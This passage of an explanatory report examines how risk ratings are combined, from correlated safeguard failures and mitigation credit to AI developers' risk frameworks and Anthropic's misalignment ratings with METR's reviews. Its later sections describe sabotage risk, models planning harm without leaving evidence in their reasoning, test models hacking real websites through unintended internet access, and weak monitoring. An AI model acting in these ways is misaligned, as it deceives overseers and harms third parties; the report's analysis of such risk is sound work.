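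Independence is much harder to achieve. Bridges and colleagues have seen some organisations in industry split one safety system into two on paper to get a lower failure probability, although both halves relied on the same controller. The body does the same thing if it credits the filter and the checker separately when both are the same language model with different instructions.

Using models from different companies helps less than it would if their errors were independent. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, had nine models from seven families judge how pairs of sentences relate. All nine were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items, where independent errors would have produced fewer than one such item. Kohli calculates that the nine models carry about as much information as two independent ones. The paper's average error rate and correlation imply that a second model is right about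 68% of the time overall, but only about 41% when the first is wrong.

Better models may make this worse. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that more accurate models agree more often when both are wrong. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports correlations of 0.74 to 0.82 between the forecasting errors of models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, and suggests overlapping training data as one reason. In the chatbot's 8% case, the correlation between the two safeguards' misses is 0.78. This measure differs from the one for forecasts, because a forecast can be wrong by degrees while a safeguard either stops an answer or misses it.

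Testing three or more safeguards in pairs doesn't show how often they all fail together. Suppose three safeguards each miss half of all cases, and any two of them both miss a quarter. All three might miss the same quarter, or there might be no case that all three miss. Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, proves that pairwise results don't determine the joint failure rate in general. All 67 models in the study failed on the same 5.2% of a set of maths problems, while a standard statistical model based on pairwise correlations predicted about 2%.

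None of these experiments tested safeguards against wrong benefits advice, so their figures can't be transferred to the chatbot. But they do make independence between safeguards a poor default assumption.

Safeguards of different kinds should share fewer causes of failure, but they can still share some. Dung and Mai compared seven techniques for making AI systems behave as intended against seven ways of failing, and tentatively concluded that the techniques shared many of these failures, with notable variation between techniques. One of these is an organisation's unwillingness to pay for safety, which could weaken every technique it uses. Attackers are another shared cause, since someone who gets round one safeguard may get past others that work similarly.

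People and software can also fail for the same reason. Under the British guidance, a check gets no credit unless there is a good reason why the checker would spot an error that the first person missed. If both use the same wrong information, the check has no benefit. In the chatbot's risk B, the official guidance might still contain the old rules. The restriction to official guidance, the checking model and staff who compare answers with that guidance would then all let the wrong advice through.

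Overloaded reviewers are another common cause. Suppose the same two staff members handle the answers that the filter flags and review the weekly sample. After a rule change, the chatbot makes more mistakes and the filter flags more answers, so the staff have less time for the sample just when it matters most. Bridges and colleagues would credit a work group only once for any one accident scenario. HSE (2016), Britain's workplace safety regulator, likewise warns that it is difficult to show that an operator's tasks are independent.

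### Mitigations that create or move risks

A mitigation can also cause harm. Suppose staff must approve every answer about eligibility before the chatbot sends it. This prevents risk B in 60% of the years when it would have happened, which lowers its likelihood from 10% to 4%. But answers now take days, so 2,000 claimants a year miss a deadline while waiting, and each loses £125.

| Risk | Expected loss before | Score before | Expected loss after | Score after |
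|---|---|---|---|---|
| B, old rules for a benefit | £500,000 | 2 × 4 = 8 | £200,000 | 1 × 4 = 4 |
| Missed deadlines while waiting for approval | None | None | £250,000 | 5 × 3 = 15 |
| Total | £500,000 | | £450,000 | |

Approval leaves claimants as a whole only £50,000 a year better off, and the new risk from delay scores higher than B did originally. An assessor who records only a deduction from B will miss this and report that approval halves the score. A smaller deduction wouldn't solve the problem, because the delay harms different people in a different way and needs its own remedy, such as extending deadlines for anyone waiting for an answer.

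Safety measures can also create new risks. Bridges and colleagues warn that unnecessary safety systems cause needless shutdowns, and that accidents can happen when the plant restarts. The British guidance points out that a leak detector can put more people in danger if operators go to investigate and the vapour ignites.

Other mitigations move the risk elsewhere. An overcautious filter might send thousands of claimants to the helpline, which the body counted as a working safeguard in its baseline. If the queues become too long, people who have never used the chatbot will also lose money.

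Mitigations can also weaken each other. *Safety and environmental standards for fuel storage sites* warns that someone who knows a colleague will check their work may take less care. Suppose the editors of the official guidance miss 10% of errors, and a new reviewer independently misses 10% of those that remain. Together they should miss 1%. If the editors relax and start missing 20%, together they will miss 2%.

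### A procedure for combining credit

The public body can avoid most of these mistakes by working through four steps for each risk:

1. **State which factor each mitigation acts on.** This is the likelihood of the harm or its severity. If a mitigation creates a new risk, that risk gets its own entry and rating.
2. **Put the mitigations in the order in which they act.** This shows which ones depend on an earlier step.
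3. **Rate each mitigation on what reaches it.** The checker's score on all wrong answers is irrelevant if it sees only those the filter missed. Measuring this takes a large test. If the body plants 100 wrong answers, only about 10 will get past the filter, and a checker that stops 2 of them could have a true rate anywhere from 3% to 56%. With 1,000 planted answers, about 100 will get past, and stopping 20 narrows the range to between 13% and 29%.
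4. **Cap the total credit where independence is unproven.** A cautious cap is to credit only the strongest mitigation. Two safeguards together can't let through more than the better one does alone, provided neither weakens the other. For the filter and the checker, this gives 10%, or level 2.

Risk C, in which the chatbot misapplies the new rules for pensioners' benefits, shows how the steps work together. It has a 90% chance of happening each year and would cost pensioners £5 million. Suppose staff reviewers notice half of all planted faults, but only a quarter of those the April test misses, because the testers and reviewers rely on the same worked cases. Suppose also that nobody else would notice the fault.

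| Order | Mitigation | Acts on | What reaches it | Effect on what reaches it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | April test before the update | Likelihood | Every fault in the update | Stops 60% |
| 2 | Weekly staff review | Severity | Faults the test missed | Notices 25%, and cuts the loss in those cases to £420,000 |
| 3 | Tracing and repaying pensioners | Severity | Faults that staff have noticed | Repays 60% of the remaining loss |

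The test lowers the likelihood to 36%. When a fault gets through, there is a 25% chance that staff notice it and repayment reduces the loss to £168,000, and a 75% chance that pensioners lose the full £5 million. The expected loss is about £1.4 million a year.

If the assessors had used the review's overall figure of 50% and assumed that repayment would reach everyone, they would have calculated an uncapped expected loss of £390,000, which is about £1 million too low. If they had not yet tested the reviewers on the faults that the April test misses, the cap would have let them credit only the April test, for an expected loss of £1.8 million, which is about £400,000 too high.

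## Combining many ratings into an overall rating and a decision

The public body has a rating for each of the chatbot's risks but must make a single decision about whether to launch. Suppose the April test is the only mitigation in place. On the older Australian matrix, risk A (wrong deadlines), risk B (old rules for a benefit) and the carers' risk are all medium, and risk C (misapplied rules for pensioners) is high. To get an overall rating, the body could take the highest of the four ratings, average them, add them up with weights, or count how many are high.

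### The highest, the average and the count

In Australia's impact assessment tool, the Digital Transformation Agency requires officials to use the highest rating from any category as the overall rating, so the chatbot would be rated high.

Here is what several rules give for four sets of ten risks, with low, medium and high numbered 1, 2 and 3:

| Ten risks | Highest | Average | Sum | Number of highs |
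|---|---|---|---|---|
| All low | Low | 1.0 | 10 | 0 |
| Nine low, one high | High | 1.2 | 12 | 1 |
| All medium | Medium | 2.0 | 20 | 0 |
| All high | High | 3.0 | 30 | 10 |

Averaging works badly when one risk stands out. Nine low risks and one high risk average 1.2, which rounds to low. Giving the high risk extra weight doesn't help much, because it would have to count 27 times as much as each of the others before the average rounded to high.

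Averaging also ranks the ten medium risks above the set that contains a high one, but this ranking fails the relabelling test. If high is scored as 20 instead of 3, the set with one high risk averages 2.9 and ranks above the ten mediums. Rankings based on the highest rating or the number of highs don't change, because they depend only on the order of the levels.

Using the highest rating as the overall rating assumes that a level means the same thing in every category. If "high" for privacy describes much milder harm than "high" for discrimination, the overall rating may come from the category with the strictest wording rather than the one with the largest risk.

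The rule also ignores every rating below the highest. While C is high, the overall rating stays the same whether the body eliminates A, B and the carers' risk or lets all three rise to high. Also reporting how many risks have each rating partly solves this problem. "High (one high, three medium)" gives a manager more information than "high" alone, and it still needs only the order of the levels.

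Some of these rules also depend on how finely the body divides its risks. Suppose it lists B as three risks, one for each of three benefits, each with a chance of about 3.3% a year and a loss of £5 million. All three are at likelihood level 1, so each scores 1 × 4 = 4, whereas B scored 8. Together with A, which scores 10, the results are:

| How the body lists B | Highest score | Average score | Sum of scores | Expected loss per year |
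|---|---|---|---|---|
| As one risk | 10 | 9 | 18 | £545,000 |
| As three risks | 10 | 5.5 | 22 | £545,000 |

Splitting B lowers the average and raises the sum, although claimants stand to lose exactly as much as before.

### What ten rare harms add up to

Several low ratings can add up to a substantial risk. Suppose ten independent harms each have a 4% chance of happening in a year, so that each is "rare" on the UK toolkit's scale. The chance of at least one happening is 1 − 0.96^10, or about 34%, which is level 3 ("possible"). With forty such harms, the chance is just over 80%, which is "almost certain", even though the highest individual likelihood rating is still "rare".

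The chance of at least one harm depends on how the harms are related:

| Relationship between the ten harms | Chance of at least one | Chance of all ten | Expected number per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| No two ever happen in the same year | 40% | 0% | 0.4 |
| Independent | 34% | Almost 0% | 0.4 |
| One shared cause always produces all ten | 4% | 4% | 0.4 |

The expected number of harms is the same in every row, so the body can add up expected losses without knowing how the harms are related. But the shared cause is the most dangerous case for an organisation that could cope with one of these harms but not with ten at once, even though the chance of at least one harm is smallest in that case.

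The assessors can't do this calculation from the labels, because "Rare" also covers a chance of 0.004%. If ten independent harms each have that chance, the chance that at least one occurs is only 0.04%. The assessors need the underlying estimates, or at least a separate judgment about all the risks together.

One way to make that judgment is to pick a loss that matters and estimate the chance of reaching it. With the April test in place, the chatbot could cost claimants at least £1 million in a year through B (10%), the carers' risk (3%) or C (36%). If these are independent, the chance that at least one occurs is 1 − 0.9 × 0.97 × 0.64, or 44%. This kind of assessment would address the EU AI Act's requirement that the overall residual risk be acceptable, which a list of separate ratings doesn't.

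### Weighted sums

Canada's questionnaire produces its overall rating from a weighted sum. The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat divides the 169 points for risk among six areas:

| Area | Questions | Maximum points |
|---|---|---|
| Data | 16 | 55 |
| Impact | 20 | 52 |
| Project | 10 | 22 |
| System | 9 | 17 |
| Algorithm | 9 | 15 |
| Decision | 1 | 8 |

The impact questions cover effects on people's rights, health and economic interests, among other things. A system that scored all 52 impact points and none elsewhere would have 31% of the total, which puts it in Level II, "moderate impact". A system that scored nothing for data could have at most 114 points, or 67%, so it couldn't reach Level IV however much harm it might do. Both cases are extreme, since a system that affects people's rights will nearly always score some points in other areas. But they show that when scores are added,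 a low score for data can offset a grave effect on someone's life.

A weighted sum is easier to defend for a long questionnaire than for a short list of risks. Many of the 65 questions cover warning signs that mean little on their own. If departments used the highest answer to any question as the overall rating, almost every system would reach the top level.

The weights matter most when overall scores are close. Stelling and colleagues scored twelve AI developers' safety frameworks on four equally weighted dimensions, and Anthropic came first with 34%, followed by OpenAI with 33%. Anthropic led because of its risk governance score, which was 49% against OpenAI's 35%. If governance had less than about 70% of the weight of each other dimension, OpenAI would come first.

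### When assessors aren't sure

When assessors can't decide on a rating, Australia's rule is to choose the higher one, while Canada's is to choose the lowest-scoring answer.

Australia's rule becomes stricter as the number of ratings grows, because officials also have to use the highest rating as the overall rating. Suppose a harmless system deserves a low rating in all eight of the tool's categories, but in each category there is a 20% chance that officials are unsure and choose medium. If these doubts are independent, 83% of such systems will get at least one medium rating and therefore need a full assessment. The extra assessments may be worthwhile, but a medium rating will sometimes reflect the officials' uncertainty rather than the system's risk.

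Canada's rule has the opposite effect. A department that knew everything about its system might score 95 points, or 56%, which puts the system at Level III. If the department doesn't know the answers to questions worth 15 of those points, the score drops to 80, or 47%, which is Level II. At Level II, a human no longer has to make the final decision.

The two rules also create different incentives to investigate. In Australia, finding out more can only lower an uncertain rating or leave it unchanged, so a team that wants a low rating has a reason to look for evidence, but also a reason not to admit uncertainty. In Canada, finding the answer to a risk question can only raise the score or leave it unchanged, so a department that wants a low level has a reason not to look for the answer.

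Canada has some protection against this. Departments complete the questionnaire at the start of the design phase and again before the system goes into production, publish the final results, and may have to provide evidence for their answers. Early in a project, many answers are unknown, and assuming the worst for each might put a modest system in Level IV. This reason for not assuming the worst is much weaker by the second assessment, but the instruction is the same.

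Keeping "unknown" as an answer would be better than either rule. The Canadian department could then report a score of 80 to 95, depending on the missing answers, and readers would see that the system might belong in either of two levels.

A range also shows which uncertainties are worth resolving. On the older Australian matrix, A is medium whether its likelihood is level 4 or level 5, so the public body doesn't need to find out which is right. The carers' risk is medium if its likelihood is "rare" and high if it is "unlikely", so more evidence about its likelihood could change the result.

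### Acceptance thresholds

An acceptance threshold is the level of risk above which an organisation won't go ahead without further action. Many organisations apply one to each risk separately. If the public body accepted any risk scoring 5 or less, B would fail with a score of 8 but would pass if it were listed as three risks scoring 4 each.

Assessors are tempted to revise an estimate that falls just above a threshold, as they are near the boundary between two bands. Such revisions can distort the results even if every estimate is honest. Suppose the true chance of a harm is 25%, the limit is 20%, and an honest estimate falls below the limit one time in three. A team that makes up to three estimates and stops at the first one below the limit will get a passing estimate 70% of the time.

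The public body can limit this by setting the threshold before anyone rates the risks, keeping every estimate, including the ones it replaced, and re-examining some of the ratings that passed as well as those that failed. A manager who oversees many assessments can also check whether implausibly many fall just under the threshold.

### Choosing what to fix first

If the chatbot fails the threshold, the body has to decide where to spend its money. Starting with the largest risk and working down the list until the money runs out may not do the most good, even if the ranking by size is perfect, because some large risks are expensive to reduce.

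Suppose the body has £62,000 and could buy any of these measures, whose costs and effects are invented:

| Risk | Expected loss per year | Cost of the measure | Reduction in expected loss | Reduction per £1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Carers' risk | £600,000 | £60,000 | £120,000 | £2 |
| B | £500,000 | £60,000 | £300,000 | £5 |
| A | £45,000 | £2,000 | £40,000 | £20 |

If the body started with the largest risk, it would buy the measure for carers, leaving too little for the one for B, and spend its last £2,000 on the one for A. The expected loss would fall by £160,000. If it started with the largest reduction per pound, it would buy the measures for A and B, and the expected loss would fall by £340,000.

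Residual ratings don't determine the last column. At best they rank the risks, but choosing between measures depends on how much each would reduce a risk and what it would cost.

Even a list of measures ordered by risk reduction per pound can mislead if the measures affect each other. In *What's Wrong with Hazard‐Ranking Systems?*, Cox (2009) concludes that when the measures' effects are uncertain and correlated, working down any priority list fails to get the most benefit. He recommends choosing the measures together, as an investor chooses a portfolio.

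For example, suppose the body can afford two of three equally priced measures. Two of the three rely on the official guidance. Each would save claimants £200,000 if the guidance is up to date, which is 80% likely, and nothing otherwise. The third relies on the helpline and has an 80% chance of saving them £150,000, independent of whether the guidance is up to date.

| Pair of measures | Expected saving | Chance of saving nothing |
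|---|---|---|
| Both that rely on the guidance | £320,000 | 20% |
| One that relies on the guidance, and the helpline | £280,000 | 4% |

A priority list would put the two guidance measures at the top. A body that badly wants to avoid a year with no protection might reasonably choose the second pair, but it would never find that option by scoring the measures one at a time. Cox found that scoring systems for terrorism, environmental hazards and business risks, among others, don't account for these correlations.

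### What AI developers say they will accept

Frontier developers, the companies that build the most capable AI models, also have to turn many judgments into a decision about whether to proceed. They can voluntarily sign the EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, published in July 2025, to show that they comply with the parts of the AI Act that apply to such models. Signatories agree to estimate the probability and severity of each systemic risk, meaning a risk of large-scale harm from the most capable models. They may give the estimate as a number, a range or a word such as "moderate", and may use a matrix of words.

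The Code is stricter about how signatories decide whether a risk is acceptable. For each systemic risk, they normally have to define measurable tiers based on what a model can do, including at least one tier that the model hasn't reached. They then have to explain how they use the tiers to decide whether each risk, and the overall risk, is acceptable, and they must leave a safety margin. They may still describe the risk itself in words.

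The frameworks developers had published by 2025 fell well short of this. Stelling and colleagues looked for a stated risk tolerance, meaning the most risk a company will accept, expressed as the probability and severity of harm. Severity might be measured in economic damage for cyberattacks and in deaths for biological weapons. All twelve companies scored below 25% on defining a risk tolerance. Their thresholds often relied on words such as "severe" or "acceptable" without measurable criteria, and none of the companies published probability or severity scores for the risks they identified.

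Stelling and colleagues give two reasons why an explicit tolerance matters. Without one, a company decides how much risk is acceptable through its choice of safeguards, and outsiders can't easily examine that decision. A written tolerance also makes it obvious when a company later relaxes its standards. Vague wording may also make the law harder to enforce. California can fine large developers up to $1 million for each violation of their own frameworks, but a violation is hard to show if the framework only requires risk to be "acceptable".

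These scores are based on companies' documents rather than their conduct, and companies may do more in private than they promise in public. Some of the documents have also changed. In February 2026, for example, Anthropic replaced the policy that Stelling and colleagues had assessed.

### Four ratings from Anthropic

Under its new policy, Anthropic publishes regular reports that rate the catastrophic risks from its Claude models. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) for February gives four ratings:

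| Risk | Overall rating |
|---|---|
| Sabotage by an AI model | Very low but not negligible |
| Automated research and development | Very low |
| Known types of chemical and biological weapons | Very low but not negligible |
| New types of chemical and biological weapons | Low, with substantial uncertainty |

Anthropic doesn't combine these four ratings into one. It concludes that the risk from each threat is low and that its work therefore passes a "societal cost-benefit test". Describing all four as low is in effect the same as using the highest rating, and it has the same limitation, because four low risks may add up to a larger one. Adding them would be difficult because they overlap. For example, Anthropic is concerned about sabotage partly because it could make other catastrophes more likely. It gives the example of sabotage increasing the chance of a global catastrophe by 50%, which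 would make the expected harm from sabotage half that from the catastrophe.

The rating for sabotage, which Anthropic later called misalignment, has changed slowly. Misalignment here means that a model acts in ways that are unethical or that its developer didn't intend. Bowman, Wagner and colleagues (2025), in *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report*, gave the first rating in October 2025, and Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026) covered a more capable model, Claude Mythos Preview, in April:

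| Date | Rating |
|---|---|
| October 2025 | Very low, but not fully negligible |
| February 2026 | Very low but not negligible |
| April 2026 | Very low, but higher than before |
| August 2026 | Low |

In April, Anthropic judged that the risk had risen but stayed within the same level, so it had to add a few words to say so. The extra words were a sensible way to deal with this range compression, but they don't show how much the risk had risen or how close it was to the next level.

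### How Anthropic reached "low"

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) for August bases its misalignment rating on eight claims. The first is that the models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, such as the ability to plan something harmful without leaving evidence in their written reasoning. Most of the others fit into a formula. For each kind of misalignment, Anthropic considers

risk = probability that it occurs × expected harm if it does × share of the harm that safeguards fail to prevent,

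and then adds up the results. The claims fill in the factors with words:

| Kind of misalignment | What Anthropic claims about it | Whether safeguards would prevent catastrophic harm |
|---|---|---|
| Already known | Expected harm is low | Likely |
| Unknown and severe, across many situations | Very unlikely to exist | Somewhat likely |
| Unknown and severe, only in particular situations | Expected harm is low | Likely |

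The other two claims are that Anthropic has considered enough of the ways a catastrophe could happen and that the risk of someone deliberately building misalignment into a model is low.

The formula is sound, but it needs numbers, and the claims are only in words. Suppose "somewhat likely" means that safeguards would prevent 60% of the harm. If "very unlikely" means 5%, the second row leaves 2% of the harm such misalignment would otherwise cause, and if it means 0.1%, the row leaves 0.04%. Both readings fit the claim, but the first gives a risk fifty times as large.

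The claims also depend on each other. The blogger thezvi, in *Anthropic Risk Report*, points to Anthropic's own admission that many of the others would fail if the first were false. If models could hide what they were doing, Anthropic would have less reason to trust either its tests for misalignment or its monitoring, much like a common-cause failure in a machine, where one fault disables several parts.

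Anthropic concluded that its claims supported a "very low" rating for the pathways it had considered, but it chose "low" because its uncertainty had increased. Like the Australian rule, this approach leaves readers unable to tell from the label whether the risk grew or the evidence got worse. SC Media's *Anthropic details new AI model, raises risk assessment for internal system tampering* (2026) attributes the change to recent cybersecurity incidents involving the company's models, which could be a reason to think the risk is higher or the evidence is weaker.

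A simpler argument supports the higher rating. As thezvi points out, Anthropic rated the risk of deliberately engineered misalignment as "low". The overall risk can't be smaller than one of its parts, so its rating had to be at least "low", even if every other part was "very low".

The claims about safeguards are the hardest for outsiders to accept. thezvi notes that in one set of Anthropic's tests, models had unintended access to the internet 141,006 times and hacked real websites in three cases. Anthropic noticed only when it reviewed its records after similar events at OpenAI. This is evidence against relying heavily on Anthropic's monitoring, though it doesn't show that the company would miss a catastrophe.

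### Why METR agreed

METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, has reviewed several of these ratings. Its review of the August rating is *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026). The reviewers' best guess was that the risk was indeed low, but mainly because the models' capabilities were limited. They placed much less weight on Anthropic's safeguards or its training of the models to behave well.

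They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and weren't confident that Anthropic's methods would have detected a higher risk. Examples that Anthropic left out of the public version made them think its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. The review was fairly brief and relied only on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have blocked or redacted the review but did neither.

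Anthropic and METR therefore gave the same label for different reasons, and the reasons matter for what happens next. Take two developers whose models would attempt a catastrophic harm if they were capable of it, with these invented figures:

| | Chance that the model is capable | Share of attempts that safeguards miss | Residual risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer 1, current model | 1% | 90% | 0.9% |
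| Developer 2, current model | 90% | 1% | 0.9% |
| Developer 1, next model | 50% | 90% | 45% |
| Developer 2, next model | 95% | 1% | 0.95% |

The two current models have the same residual risk, so they would get the same label. When both developers release more capable models, the risk from the first developer's model rises fiftyfold, while the risk from the second developer's model hardly changes. An inherent rating would have distinguished the current models, since only the second developer's is dangerous without its safeguards.

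If METR is right, Anthropic is closer to the first developer than its argument implies, and the low rating will stop being justified as its models improve. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) had also agreed with the rating partly because the models' capabilities were limited, and Anthropic's models became much more capable in the year between the two reviews.

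The second developer's rating has a different weakness, because it holds only while the safeguards work. Anthropic's February rating for known chemical and biological weapons relied partly on classifiers, programs that screen conversations for dangerous content. *Anthropic Risk Report* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the company later found its bioweapon classifiers had been off for 11 months, across 133 million exchanges with contractors, and revised its February verdict.

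METR has also agreed with a rating while rejecting the argument for it. In May, METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's February rating of "very low" for automated research, which relied partly on a survey of how staff used the model. METR found the sample too small and the questions too coarse, and noticed that Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a no. METR would probably have disagreed with the rating based on Anthropic's report alone, but agreed because of later evidence, including its own tests of the model.

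### A low risk that may still cross a threshold

A risk can be low even after a model reaches the point at which its developer promised to act. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's models was low in mid-July, but finds it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold for automated research.

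These two judgments are compatible, because an early warning is supposed to come before the risk is high. But they mean a board can't decide what to do from the risk rating alone. It also needs to know whether the model has reached the threshold and whether the threshold has changed.

Anthropic's August report changed its thresholds for automated research and new biological weapons. thezvi found the new wording for automated research acceptable but harder to parse, and worries that the biological weapons threshold now covers too few routes to harm. He accepts that companies sometimes have good reasons to relax a rule, but thinks they should need much stronger reasons when a model is about to break it.

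## Alternatives to arithmetic on ordinal ratings

The public body can avoid most of the trouble with multiplying and adding ranks without estimating every risk in pounds. Several methods are available, and each needs more information than the one above it:

| Method | What it needs | What it repairs | What it leaves unrepaired |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dominance | The two ratings | Rankings that depend on how someone numbered the levels | Many pairs of risks stay unranked |
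| Decision table | An agreed action for each pair of ratings | The same, and it always gives an answer | No order among risks with the same action |
| Powers of ten | A rough estimate of each probability and loss | Scores that don't follow expected loss | Rounding errors |
| Ranges and simulation | A low and a high estimate for each quantity | Rounding errors and hidden uncertainty | Thin evidence, forgotten risks and value judgements |

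### Rules that use only the order

A dominance rule uses only the order of the levels. One risk ranks above another if it is at least as high on both scales and higher on at least one. Otherwise, the rule leaves the two unranked.

| Risk | Likelihood, severity | Ranks above | Expected loss per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| C, misapplied rules for pensioners | (5, 4) | A and B | £4.5m |
| Carers' risk | (1, 5) | None | £600,000 |
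| B, old rules for a benefit | (2, 4) | None | £500,000 |
| A, wrong deadlines | (5, 2) | None | £45,000 |

Only two of the six possible pairs are ranked. The body still gets a shortlist of C and the carers' risk, since nothing ranks above either. Those two have the largest expected losses, but this is partly luck. If the chance of the carers' risk were 1% instead of 3%, its expected loss would be £200,000, well below B's, but it would still be on the shortlist.

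Dominance doesn't fix range compression either. Under dominance, the April test looks better than tracing and repaying pensioners, although both leave C with the same expected loss.

If the body needs an answer for every risk, it can agree in advance what to do about each pair of ratings. For example:

| Severity | Likelihood 1 or 2 | Likelihood 3 to 5 |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | The director decides, using a numerical estimate | Do not launch |
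| 4 | Name an owner and check monthly | Do not launch without a tested mitigation |
| 1 to 3 | Record and review each year | Fix within three months |

This table is laid out like a risk matrix, but its cells contain actions instead of levels of risk, which removes the temptation to average them or subtract a mitigation from them. Each of the body's four risks gets a different action. The body should agree on the table before it rates anything, because a team that already knows C's rating has a reason to argue for a milder action in that cell. The table doesn't determine whether A or B should be funded first, and a likelihood of 21% still gets a different action from one of 19%.

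Whichever rule the body uses, it can report the two ratings side by side. A manager who reads that C fell from (5, 4) to (3, 4) can see that the April test makes the harm less likely but no less severe, which isn't clear from a fall from 20 to 12. However, the manager then has to weigh likelihood against severity, which is hard to do consistently for forty risks.

### Levels that are powers of ten

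Adding levels works when each level covers a tenfold band, and the body can apply the same idea without bands. The assessors estimate each probability and loss, round it to the nearest power of ten and add the exponents. A number rounds up if it is more than about 3.2 times the power of ten below it, so a loss of £50,000 counts as 10⁵ and one of £20 million as 10⁷.

| Risk | Chance and loss | Whole powers | Half powers | Expected loss |
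|---|---|---|---|---|
| C | 90%, £5m | 0 + 7 = 7 | 0 + 6.5 = 6.5 | £4.5m |
| Carers' risk | 3%, £20m | −2 + 7 = 5 | −1.5 + 7.5 = 6 | £600,000 |
| B | 10%, £5m | −1 + 7 = 6 | −1 + 6.5 = 5.5 | £500,000 |
| A | 90%, £50,000 | 0 + 5 = 5 | 0 + 4.5 = 4.5 | £45,000 |

With rounding to whole powers of ten, B scores 6 and A scores 5, which is the right order. But the carers' risk ties with A, even though the carers' risk has 13 times the expected loss. Rounding can change each quantity by a factor of about 3.2, so the expected loss implied by the total can be wrong by a factor of ten in either direction, and two risks with the same total can differ almost a hundredfold.

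Rounding to half powers of ten (roughly 1, 3, 10, 30 and so on) reduces the largest error in the total to a factor of about 3.2. It also puts all four risks in the right order, although two risks half a step apart could still end up in the wrong order. Finer rounding would be more accurate, but an assessor who can rate that finely might as well record the estimate itself.

A mitigation that stops 90% of cases still subtracts 1, and the April test, which stops 60%, subtracts 0.4. The 0.4 rounds to 0 in whole powers of ten and to 0.5 in half powers, so an organisation whose mitigations mostly prevent between a third and three-quarters of cases should use half powers.

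### How closely car safety classes fit

ISO 26262, the car safety standard, relies on this kind of addition. Its classes run from S0 to S3 for injury severity, from E0 to E4 for exposure (how often the driving situation arises) and from C0 to C3 for controllability (how hard it is for a driver to avoid the harm). According to *On the Application of ISO 26262 in Control Design for Automated Vehicles* (Schildbach, 2018), a total of 7, 8, 9 or 10 gives an automotive safety integrity level (ASIL) of A, B, C or D, with D the strictest. A total of 6 or less, or a zero on any scale, requires only ordinary quality management.

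Electronic Design's *Understanding ISO 26262 ASILs* gives the example of a situation that takes up 1% to 10% of operating time (E3), in which at least 90% of drivers can usually avoid harm (C2) and the injuries could be life-threatening (S3). The ratings total 3 + 2 + 3 = 8, or ASIL B.

Exposure and controllability come close to meeting the condition for adding. The standard puts an order of magnitude between neighbouring classes, and Electronic Design infers from the examples that this means a factor of ten. In practice the classes are less precise. The definition of C2 doesn't specify which drivers it covers or how often "usually" means, and exposure to black ice on a bridge differs between Florida and Manitoba.

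Adding severity classes is harder to justify, because it treats each class as ten times as bad as the one below, and the injury scale they come from doesn't establish that. A malfunction rated S3, E3 and C3 totals 9, and so does one rated S2, E4 and C3, so under the standard, injuries one class less severe offset about ten times as much exposure. That may be reasonable, but it is a judgement about how bad different injuries are, which crash data can't confirm.

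The requirements attached to the levels are only partly consistent with tenfold steps. Schildbach lists two sets of limits, in failures per billion hours:

| Level | Parts with a safety record from earlier use | Random hardware failures |
|---|---|---|
| D | 1 | 10 |
| C | 10 | 100 |
| B | 100 | 100 |
| A | 1,000 | Not listed |

The limits for parts with a record rise tenfold at each level, as the addition implies. The hardware limits are the same for levels B and C, so an extra point in the total does not always change the hardware limit.

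The rule about zeros is less arbitrary than it looks. It changes the result for only two combinations: S0 with E4 and C3, and C0 with E4 and S3. Both total 7 and would otherwise be ASIL A, but the first can't injure anybody and the second is controllable in general.

Engineers also use an ASIL to decide how carefully to build something, rather than as a direct measure of risk. *Risk Management Core* (2023) notes that the standard estimates risk only implicitly, and merges the amount of risk to remove with the reliability required of the safety measures. In use, the total is therefore closer to the public body's decision table than to an expected loss, which makes the rough severity classes more tolerable.

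Adding the severity, exposure and controllability classes is less informative for automated cars. Schildbach points out that controllability will generally be C3 when the person in the car may be unable to drive. The controllability rating then does little to distinguish one hazard from another. *Re-imagining ISO 26262 in the Age of Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) proposes a more detailed measure of controllability. Engineers would record it and the test evidence beside the severity and exposure classes, so that a reviewer could trace how they chose the class.

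### Wide bands for AI catastrophes

Nuclear and aerospace engineers have long used probabilistic risk assessment, which breaks an accident into steps and estimates the probability of each. *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* (Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues, 2025) applies this method to general-purpose AI. Assessors trace a path from a feature of the system to a harm, then multiply three probabilities: that a dangerous capability exists, that someone misuses it if it exists, and that harm follows if they misuse it. Multiplying is valid because, as in the audit risk formula, each probability after the first is conditional on the earlier steps.

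The assessors then put the answer into one of nine likelihood levels, most of which cover a tenfold range, and choose one of six severity levels. A spreadsheet looks up each pair in a table of risk levels from 0 to 9.

The likelihood levels would suit addition, but the severity levels wouldn't. Measured in deaths, they start at 1, 20, 700, 40,000, 3.5 million and 500 million, so the steps grow from 20-fold to about 140-fold. In much of the table, a step on either scale raises the risk level by one. A 57-fold increase in deaths can therefore count for no more than a tenfold increase in likelihood, and some risks come out in the wrong order. These figures use the lower limit of each band:

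| Deaths | Probability | Expected deaths | Risk level |
|---|---|---|---|
| 700 | 1 in 10 | 70 | 7 |
| 3.5 million | 1 in 10,000 | 350 | 6 |

Wisakanto and colleagues combine ratings by taking maximums. Team members first rate each scenario independently, then discuss large disagreements and keep the highest remaining estimate. Each group of system features takes the level of its worst scenario, and the system's overall level is that of its worst group. This is meant to keep milder risks from diluting serious ones. But every step favours the higher figure, so a larger team or a longer list of scenarios will tend to give the same system a higher level. An organisation comparing two systems would need to keep the team size and the number of scenarios the same for both.

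The method also produces a grid showing the number of scenarios at each pair of likelihood and severity levels. Readers who distrust the lookup table can use the grid instead, since it keeps the information that the table merges.

### Ranges and simulation

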